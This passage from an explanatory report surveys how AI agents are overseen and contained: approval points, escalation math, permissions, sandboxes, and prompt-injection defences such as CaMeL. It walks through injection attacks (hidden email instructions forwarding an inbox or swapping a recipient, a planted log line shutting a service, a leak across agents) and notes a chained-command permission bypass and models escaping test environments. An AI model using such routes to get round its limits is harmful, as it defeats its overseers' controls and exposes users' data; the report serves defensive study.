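Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes the milder position that full autonomy is premature.

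"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (Mitchell et al., 2025) bases its argument on a review of values and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy. It also defines full autonomy inconsistently. Its table of levels counts any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include a coding agent locked in a sandbox, but its phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exclude that agent. The paper's objection is much stronger under the narrower definition, because it then concerns agents that can escape their limits.

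The best reply is that no agent should be able to escape its limits, but firm limits can protect people better than nominal human control. An agent that can only read a company's sales records can't delete them, even if it works unwatched and an attacker hijacks it. If it could delete them with a person's approval, that person might approve a harmful deletion, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command. Approval is largely a formality when the reviewer lacks what *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists as necessary: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome.

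Mitchell and Ghosh accept part of this reply in their later paper with Passi. They recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for real decisions. They still reject the idea that better-aligned models will make human oversight obsolete.

Opponents of full autonomy need to show that human control prevents harm at the speed and volume of an agent's work. The 1980 false alarm supports only the narrower claim that people can catch an error when they have separate warning systems to compare. A user looking at a one-line permission prompt has no second source to check it against.

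Defenders of bounded autonomy need to show that the limits hold when an agent is mistaken, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own, and that the worst the agent can do within those limits is tolerable. The most useful evidence would compare the same tasks under human approval and under tighter limits, measuring both the harm done and the work finished. Neither paper by Mitchell and colleagues makes this comparison, nor does Safin and Balta's.

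For now, the case for bounded autonomy is strongest when an agent can only read non-sensitive material or make changes that people can fully undo, and weakest when the task requires an irreversible action, such as paying a supplier. A designer can cap the amount and restrict the recipients, but the agent still has to make the payment to complete the task.

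## Where should the remaining human decisions go?

A payment to a supplier is a natural place for a human decision, because the company may never get the money back. Someone could approve the agent's plan for the week's invoices in advance, confirm each transfer as it comes up, or check the bank statement on Friday.

### Six kinds of oversight point

| Oversight point | What it catches | What it misses |
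|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal or method, before the agent has done any work | Problems that appear only during the work, and departures from the plan |
| Fixed checkpoint, such as before every transfer | Errors visible at that step, even when the agent is confident | Harm done between checkpoints, and errors that a tired reviewer approves |
| Escalation on risk or uncertainty | Unusual cases, without stopping the routine ones | Confident mistakes, and risks that no rule anticipated |
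| Spending or time limit | Endless loops, and losses above the limit | Any harm that is cheap and quick to do |
| Live interruption | Visible mistakes, while there is still time to correct them | Fast actions, and anything that happens while nobody is watching |
| Review afterwards | Errors that show only in the finished work, and patterns across many runs | The chance to prevent anything irreversible |

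Plan approval can save the most work, but people may approve a plan without reading it carefully. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, reports that engineers approved 82% of the plans from an earlier system called HULA, but notes that approval alone doesn't show how well anyone understood them. It also cites interviews with experienced developers, who sometimes assumed the agent had followed the approved plan and so reviewed less of the code. *Waypoint* proposes keeping the plan after the run, alongside evidence of what the agent did, so that the user can compare the two.

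A plan also cannot cover what the agent has yet to discover. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, and a tool for asking a simulated person about it. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of these problems when it could explore the database as it worked, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Designers should therefore expect most of the important questions to come up after the planning stage.

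Live interruption could cover that later stage if people watched the agent run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) divides developers' oversight into four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing the result. According to interviews cited in *Waypoint*, developers rarely monitor agents as they run. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of practitioners said they review changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee complained that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

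A limit works even if nobody is paying attention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), which rates agents by inspecting their code, counts a missing cap on rounds or automatic replies as a sign of higher autonomy. Claude Code limits failures by returning the user to manual approval after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But limits restrict only quantity, so an agent with a $500 budget can still delete a customer database for a fraction of a cent.

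Reviewers who see only the finished work may miss the choices behind it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent made on a long task without telling its user. For example, an invoice agent might assume that any bill that doesn't list a currency is in dollars. The payments would look normal, so the reviewer would have no reason to check the assumption unless the agent had reported it.

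Each point misses something, so most systems need several. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each type of action, including transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Low-risk browsing may need only a log and a later check, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or an approval. For the invoice agent, a company might require confirmation for any new recipient, cap the daily total and check a sample of routine payments each week.

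### When asking pays

Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action that goes ahead costs L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer catches a fraction r of the wrong actions, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − r) × p × L. But the question also costs c, in the reviewer's time and the delay to the work. Asking is cheaper when

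c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L,

which simplifies to r × p × L > c.

If an action has a 1% chance of being wrong and a possible loss of $5,000, the expected loss, p × L, is $50. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, would reduce that loss by $6.80. One that catches 89%, like the automated check in the same experiment, would reduce it by $44.50. If each review costs $15, the company should pay for it only at the higher catch rate.

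A reviewer's catch rate can also change during the day. The same review is worth $8.50 at the testers' early rate of about 17%, but only $2.50 at their later rate of about 5%. If fatigue caused the decline, every extra prompt makes the reviewer less careful with the next one, and c doesn't include that cost.

The formula also leaves out harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them and each refusal wastes $50 of work, every question costs about $2.50 more on average. Designers seldom know any of these numbers precisely, but rough values are enough to decide many cases. For example, if 1% of an AI system's $20 purchases are mistakes, reviewing each purchase is worth at most 20 cents, even if the reviewer catches every mistake.

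Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agents that take the initiative, *Proactive Service Agents*, that a question has no informational value if no answer would change what the agent does next. In their account, an agent may not act without permission, however large the expected benefit, and may not infer permission from a user's past behaviour.

*Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that adapts to its user, relaxes some checks and keeps others fixed. In a test with a simulated user who had approved 95% of earlier requests, it checked in less often and stopped asking for plan approval on low-risk work. It still had to stop for signs of serious risk, such as a change to security-sensitive files.

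### How an agent can know when to ask

The simplest trigger for human approval is a fixed rule, such as "ask before sending money to a new recipient". AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision about which actions need approval. A language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent shouldn't make that decision, because an attacker could use the content to make a dangerous request look low-risk.

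Rules work poorly for ambiguity. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. No rule forbids using the microwave, but the robot should ask which bowl. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a method called KnowNo for cases like this:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
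2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. Its probabilities for the five letters serve as confidence scores.
3. The system keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose between them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets of answers that include the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct option in each. For every example, they calculate one minus the model's confidence in the correct option. For a success rate of 85%, they sort the 400 numbers from lowest to highest and use the 341st (401 × 0.85, rounded up) as the threshold.

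Suppose that number is 0.8. The threshold is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because the model gave the correct option at least 20% confidence in about 85% of the examples. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal bowl 40%, both options meet the threshold, so the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 90%, no other option can reach 20%, so the robot goes ahead.

If the designer accepts an error rate of ε, the set is guaranteed to contain the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. The robot then chooses correctly at least that often, if the person always picks the right option from the set. In practice, Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence given the particular examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the step where the model was least confident in the right answer,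 so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

KnowNo doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate, because a poor model produces larger sets of options, which lead to more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards options D and E, but the method still met its target by asking in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples, and it covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen tests, the robot's plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

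In a test where a robot arm sorted food by a person's partly hidden preferences, the robot completed 74% of tasks with KnowNo, against a target of 75%, and 38% without help. With KnowNo, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, but the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary work.

The guarantee is also an average that counts every error equally. A robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its mistakes in the few cases where a mistake could start a fire. KnowNo estimates whether the agent might be wrong, so a designer still has to consider how much harm a mistake would do.

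The method's main assumption is that new situations will resemble the examples. Agents on the open web meet situations unlike any in the examples, and an attacker can create such situations deliberately. Later work has mostly tried to ask people fewer questions. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, consults a second model when the first model's set has several options. It keeps the options that appear in both sets and asks a person only if more than one is left. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands over to a stronger model when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. This worked in simulations but failed when the estimates were badly calibrated, and it is still uncertain whether real models' estimates are good enough.

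*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models weigh the costs sensibly. If the reviewer is always right (r = 1), then under the formula above an agent should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 1 − c/L. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%. The researchers gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold, so a company that switches models may unintentionally change how often its agent escalates.

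Telling GPT-5-mini the cost ratio and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model made the right decision every time after training on worked examples of the calculation, but its score fell to about 84% without the accuracy figure. Real tasks rarely come with such a figure, and most of the models overestimated their own accuracy.

The agents in the study by Trinh and colleagues had to notice for themselves that information was missing. With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, they solved 5–39% of the database tasks and 1–9% of the software tasks. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex filled only 14% of the gaps because it rarely asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 59%, but almost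 two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

These results probably exaggerate how much not asking hurts performance in everyday use, where a sensible guess is often good enough, because the researchers kept only tasks in which guessing almost always failed. Newer models may also do better, since models can be trained to ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, including in a field outside its training.

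### How people and agents share the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how these choices work out in real use. It draws on complete Claude Code sessions and on about a million tool calls from other companies' agents, each seen without the rest of its run.

Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

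People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who has turned off the prompts can correct a running agent only by interrupting it, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The study doesn't measure whether interruptions came in time to prevent harm. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

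Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested approval before an action in only 11%. Anthropic warns that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments, which would fit what Trinh and colleagues found.

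Of the tool calls made by the other companies' agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

If that last figure is right, a system that asked only about irreversible actions would ask about one action in 125. But Claude classified the actions from single tool calls, tended to overestimate human involvement, and couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes, so the share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that answers customers.

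Newer figures suggest that people already concentrate on plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than 100. Novices' instructions typically led to five actions and experts' to twelve. The analysis excludes runs with no user present, where a question may go unanswered.

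### When reviewers can't keep up

Even one question in 125 actions is too many if a company runs enough agents. A reviewer who takes three minutes per request can answer 20 an hour. If 30 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour, and after three hours a new request waits 90 minutes. The reviewer can clear the backlog only by reading faster, which is likely to lower the share of errors they catch.

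AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends monitoring queue length and setting a time-out on every request, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system takes a safe default. It also describes a tier of medium-risk actions that go ahead while the system notifies an operator. AWS's security guidance is stricter and requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk changes. For a coding agent that edits files all day, that requirement would recreate the stream of prompts that people stop reading.

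A reviewer can also approve a routine operation once for all future cases. AWS advises limiting each such approval to a specific command or resource, never a whole type of action. For the remaining decisions, reviewers should see the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences.

If nobody answers an approval request, the usual default is to block the action. Treating silence as consent would let an agent act without approval whenever its reviewers were overwhelmed. Blocking a payment may cost only a late fee, but delay can do more harm in other settings.

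On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests spiked. The backlog delayed some responses, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

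Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this one, it paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo doesn't report how many requests arrived, how long the cars waited or how many people were answering, so outsiders can't tell whether more staff would have been enough.

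Average demand would have been a poor guide to how many staff Waymo needed, because one event led many cars to send requests at the same time. The same could happen to a company's software agents if a service they all use goes down or changes its format. A reviewer who can give one answer to all the agents could clear such a backlog quickly. That answer deserves more care than an ordinary approval, because a mistake would affect every agent.

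## How can the system's possible actions be limited?

If an agent can't take an action, no one has to review requests for it. Suppose a company doesn't want its invoice agent to delete supplier records. It can write "never delete a record" in the agent's instructions, or give the agent a database account without permission to delete. Restricting the account is more reliable, because the database will reject a delete command even if the model misreads the instruction or follows a hidden one in an email instead.

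IMDA recommends using access controls instead of prompts to block tools, especially for risky actions. Prompts vary from one user to another, while an organisation can enforce a system-level rule for everyone. IMDA accepts that a model-based check may work better for harms that are hard to define in a fixed rule, such as offensive text.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes limits for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many machines. The paper assumes that a successful prompt injection gives the attacker full control of the agent's tool calls. Any limit that would fail under this assumption depends on the model's good behaviour.

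### Permissions, identities and credentials

Least privilege starts with limiting which tools an agent has. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has current documentation may not need web search. But ordinary permissions are often too coarse. A Kubernetes administrator can let an agent change how many copies of a service run, but the basic permission system can't stop the agent from choosing zero, which shuts the service down. Podala Narasimha adds a rule that restricts the number. Both the gateway that handles the agent's tool calls and the server that carries them out enforce the rule, so an agent that steals a credential and bypasses the gateway still can't choose zero.

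An agent also needs its own identity. If it shares an employee's login, nobody can tell from the logs which of them deleted a file, or revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. But a separate identity can let people get around limits on their own access. For example, a junior employee who isn't allowed to see the chief executive's salary could ask an HR agent that can read every salary. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The usual remedy is to let the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do. IMDA gives a similar rule, but notes that current identity systems struggle when an agent serves several people with different permissions or starts agents of its own.

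Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a mistake or theft can do damage. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose case IMDA published, issues its payroll agent a new credential for each monthly run. The credential lists which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept, and the most it may transfer in total. Protected hardware checks every action against these terms. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing an account number. The limit on the total wouldn't prevent the agent from swapping two employees' payments, though, because the total would be the same.

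### Sandboxes, allowlists and budgets

An agent that writes and runs its own code needs a sandbox, because nobody can list in advance everything the code might do. The usual sandbox is a container, which gives a program its own files but shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A flaw in that core can let the code escape. Podala Narasimha recommends a stronger barrier, such as a small virtual machine, with no credentials or internet access. Models have escaped from some test environments, so a sandbox shouldn't be the only limit.

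An allowlist blocks everything that is not on it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can contact only the gateway, the model's server and the service that looks up network addresses. The agent must connect to the model, so whatever the agent reads still reaches the company that runs the model.

Budgets, such as a cap on changes per hour, work well against an agent that keeps restarting a service because it has misdiagnosed the fault. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm because they can happen without an attacker.

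*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting limits on an agent's actions, starting with a sandbox, then file and network restrictions, then a cap on spending. It notes that OpenAI's Codex can offer a fully automatic mode because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

### The same action in different environments

Changing a setting on a test system may be harmless, but the same change on a live system could stop customers from paying. Podala Narasimha therefore sets limits by both action and environment. In the table below, "staging" means a copy of the live system where changes are tried first.

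| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as drafting a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Goes ahead and notifies people | Needs approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a service | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

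An agent investigating errors in a live payment service can read the logs without approval, but an engineer must approve a restart. If an attacker plants a line in the logs that leads the agent to request zero running copies of the service, which would shut it down, the gateway blocks the request without sending it to anyone for approval.

An approval in this scheme covers one exact command and then expires. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows the risk of a broader approval. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and the system treats her approval as permission for the next message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can then make the system send her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so the system blocks her real reply.

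The table is useful only if the environments are really separate. If a development machine holds a password that works in production, the agent can change the live system without approval. Reading logs may also do harm if they contain customer data, so Podala Narasimha's design removes sensitive details before the agent sees them. The paper doesn't measure how many attacks the design stops or how much work it blocks.

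### Two designs for an email assistant

Permissions alone don't protect an email assistant like Meta's hypothetical Email-Bot, because its job requires it to both read strangers' messages and send its own. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the budget report. An attacker has hidden two instructions in that email: forward the whole inbox to the attacker, and use the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

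The simplest defence is to remove the send tool as soon as the assistant reads untrusted mail. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that withdrawing every tool an injection could call prevents any leak beyond what the task would allow. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that private data doesn't affect when the model obeys an injection. The withdrawal must also take effect by the first untrusted read and last for the rest of the run. An assistant limited this way can't send Bob the report. Dongol notes that a system that blocked every call would also count as secure, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

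A less drastic defence is to fix the plan before the assistant reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this plan-then-execute. For Bob's report, it works like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and nothing else.
2. It writes a plan: open the latest email, find Bob's address, send the report to that address.
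3. The harness locks the plan and will run only those steps.
4. The harness opens the email, and the model reads it and fills in the address.
5. The harness sends the report.

The instruction to forward the inbox fails because the plan has no such step. But the attacker can still change the address in step 4 and receive the report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the plan fixes which actions happen and in what order, but untrusted text can still alter their details.

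Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, address this weakness with a system called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record the text's source and who may read it.
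3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts an address. The address inherits the email's tags, and the planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as "send documents only to trusted recipients".
5. The attacker's address fails the check, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he welcomed a defence that relies on established security engineering instead of more AI, but he worried that people would have to write and maintain the policies. If Bob's real address is also unfamiliar, the user has to approve it, and a user who sees many such requests may stop reading them.

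CaMeL also can't guarantee that the content is true, because its policies only control where the content goes. If the task is to summarise an email for Bob, an attacker who wrote the email can still distort the summary.

### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks that researchers can plant in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Most later teams have found a larger drop in task completion.

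*SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw*'s own system, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59, though the adapter may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), CaMeL was tested with four recent models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. It completed 13 to 17 of them with its policies turned off and 4 to 6 with them on.

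Separating the planner from the data lowers task completion even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to specialists. Completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models may therefore reduce the loss, though they won't necessarily eliminate it.

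The planning model has to write its program before it sees the data. For example, it can't read a complaint and then decide what work it requires, unless it has already written a branch for each possibility. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled software projects, shopping and daily errands, because it couldn't plan the work in advance.

Operating a computer through its screen is harder still, because the planner can't know in advance which windows or pop-ups will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote many alternative branches beforehand, and a separate model checked the screen to choose between them. This kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance. An attacker could still steer the agent down a harmful branch, for instance with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

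Related designs also reduce the number of completed tasks. In *SPA* (2026), completion fell from 53% to 29% when the researchers turned on the information-flow checks. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), enforced limits reduced completion by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. These designs also slow the system down. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), processing ten emails can take more than ten seconds.

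The benefit to users is harder to measure, because recent models already resist the standard attacks. Even without policies, all four models in Zhou and colleagues' study resisted all 105 attacks on the messaging tasks. The researchers then simulated a worst case by making their own system's helper agents follow the injected instructions. In that test, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them.

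CaMeL's main benefit is therefore protection against attacks that aren't in the benchmarks. This protection may be worth a large loss of convenience for an agent that can transfer money or read medical records, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

### Simple controllers and shields

Aircraft engineers have long had to use complex software they can't fully verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a solution called the Simplex architecture. A sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, well-understood one stands by. Monitoring software switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the range of conditions from which the simple controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller has a backup based on the older 747's controller.

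*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to programs that learn by trial and error. Software called a "shield" checks each action the program chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In another version, the shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from.

The shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it is one from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, whatever its environment does. To find these states, software starts with every state that isn't already harmful. It removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the system within the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

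For example, a robot on a row of five squares can move left, move right or stay where it is. Square 5 is a pit, and square 4 is ice, so a robot on square 4 slides into the pit whatever it tries to do. The calculation starts with squares 1 to 4, then removes square 4 because no action there is safe. That leaves squares 1 to 3, where the robot can always stay put. The shield therefore stops the robot from moving right from square 3. A simpler rule, "never choose to enter the pit", would allow that move, and the robot would then slide into the pit.

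A spending cap is a very simple shield. The state is the amount spent so far, and the agent may make a payment only if the new total stays within the cap. A shield can also guard against less obvious dangers, such as deleting a database's last backup. The deletion destroys no live data, but it leaves the database in a position like the icy square, because the next disk failure would cause permanent data loss. A shield that accounts for disk failures would block the deletion.

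The guarantee depends on an accurate model of what each action can cause. If square 3 is also icy and the designer doesn't know it, the shield will let the robot slide into the pit. Designers can build such a model for a budget or a small set of database operations, but nobody has one for the open web. The Simplex architecture also needs a simple controller that can take over. An office agent can often stop instead, but stopping halfway through a payroll run might leave some employees unpaid.

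### Limiting the conditions

Driverless cars also have limits on when and where they may operate. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a driving system is designed to work in, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. For example, a car might drive itself only on mapped streets in one city, below 60 km/h and never in snow. It can brake and steer as needed within that domain, but it shouldn't drive itself outside it.

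A software agent can have such a domain if ordinary software can measure the conditions that define it. For example, a company could let its agent change live systems only while an engineer is on duty, or process invoices only in currencies the company has tested. Similarly, the columns of Podala Narasimha's table set different permissions depending on where the agent is working.

Other important conditions are harder to measure, such as whether an email is deceptive or a request is unusual. The harness has no instrument that detects these directly, and if the designer asks a model to judge them, the limit again depends on a model. Websites can also change overnight, so an agent may end up operating in conditions its designers never tested, without any sign that this has happened.

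Conditions can also change while the system is working. Waymo's cars were already on the road when San Francisco's traffic lights failed. A company that requires an engineer on duty has to check that one is there before each risky action, and decide what the agent should do if the engineer leaves halfway through a job. A domain like this is useful, but it can't cover everything that makes a situation unfamiliar.

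### How limits fail

An agent with general-purpose tools can get around narrow restrictions. For example, a rule against opening a certain file with the usual commands is little use if the agent can also run Python. Zhou and colleagues point out that a rule that only checks the text of commands can't detect what a script does. They also cite a fault reported in Claude Code in March 2026, in which the permission check covered only the first of several commands joined together, so an agent could run a forbidden command by putting a harmless one before it. A restriction in the operating system is stronger because it blocks access to the file whatever program tries to open it.

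Even a short list of seemingly harmless commands can be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only search for files and move them, which an injected instruction could make find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Willison, responding to Anthropic's claims for its automated check, described a software package whose instructions include downloading some model files before testing. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs could steal all the data the agent can reach. He concluded that agents should run without access to data or tools that could do harm if misused.

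Rules that check one action at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL applies its policies to each tool call when it happens, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "close every security incident you open". *CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before it runs and returns any violation to the planning model, which can repair the plan. This check covers only what the plan shows, so CaMeL still has to check the actual data during the run.

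Limits can also fail when one agent passes information to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the results, and a third emailed the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent through the summary. That agent treated the coordinator's message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with separate protection for each agent, and never with the fix.

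A limit can also work as written and still allow harmful actions or block legitimate ones. *Bounded Agents* describes 14 cases in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as a change to a scheduled payment. A rule that allows the agent to change payments would allow both the user's change and the attacker's. The designer could add a list of approved recipients, but then the agent would refuse to pay any new supplier until someone updated the list.

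Huang and Zhou describe the aim as the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job. Finding it takes some trial and error, and companies are mostly pushed towards looser limits, because users notice a blocked task immediately but may never notice an unnecessary permission. A company can resist this pressure by recording each blocked action and granting only the missing permission. It should also remove permissions that the agent hasn't used.

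## Can an automated reviewer take the approver's place?

Permissions can't separate a wanted action from an unwanted one when both use the same command. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether automated checks respect authorisation, gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while a delegation is active but not after someone revokes it. So a person or a program has to compare the action with what the user agreed to. Since people who answer hundreds of permission prompts do this badly, some companies now give the job to a second language model.

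Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic published its design and first error rates in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, both in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

### Which actions get a review

Auto mode sorts every tool call into one of three tiers:

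1. The harness immediately runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with anything the user's own rules allow.
2. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder without a review.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web fetches and edits outside the project.

The first two tiers save time and money, because a coding agent spends much of its time reading and editing files and each review adds a delay. Anthropic justifies the second tier by saying that users can inspect edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. But an edit inside the project can have effects outside it, for instance if the file controls a running service. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on cloud and software operations and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something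 were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never received.

The user's own rules could create a larger gap, because a rule that allows any Python command would let the riskiest commands run without review. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that broad, though Anthropic admits that its list of them is bound to be incomplete. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode.

### A fast check, then a slower one

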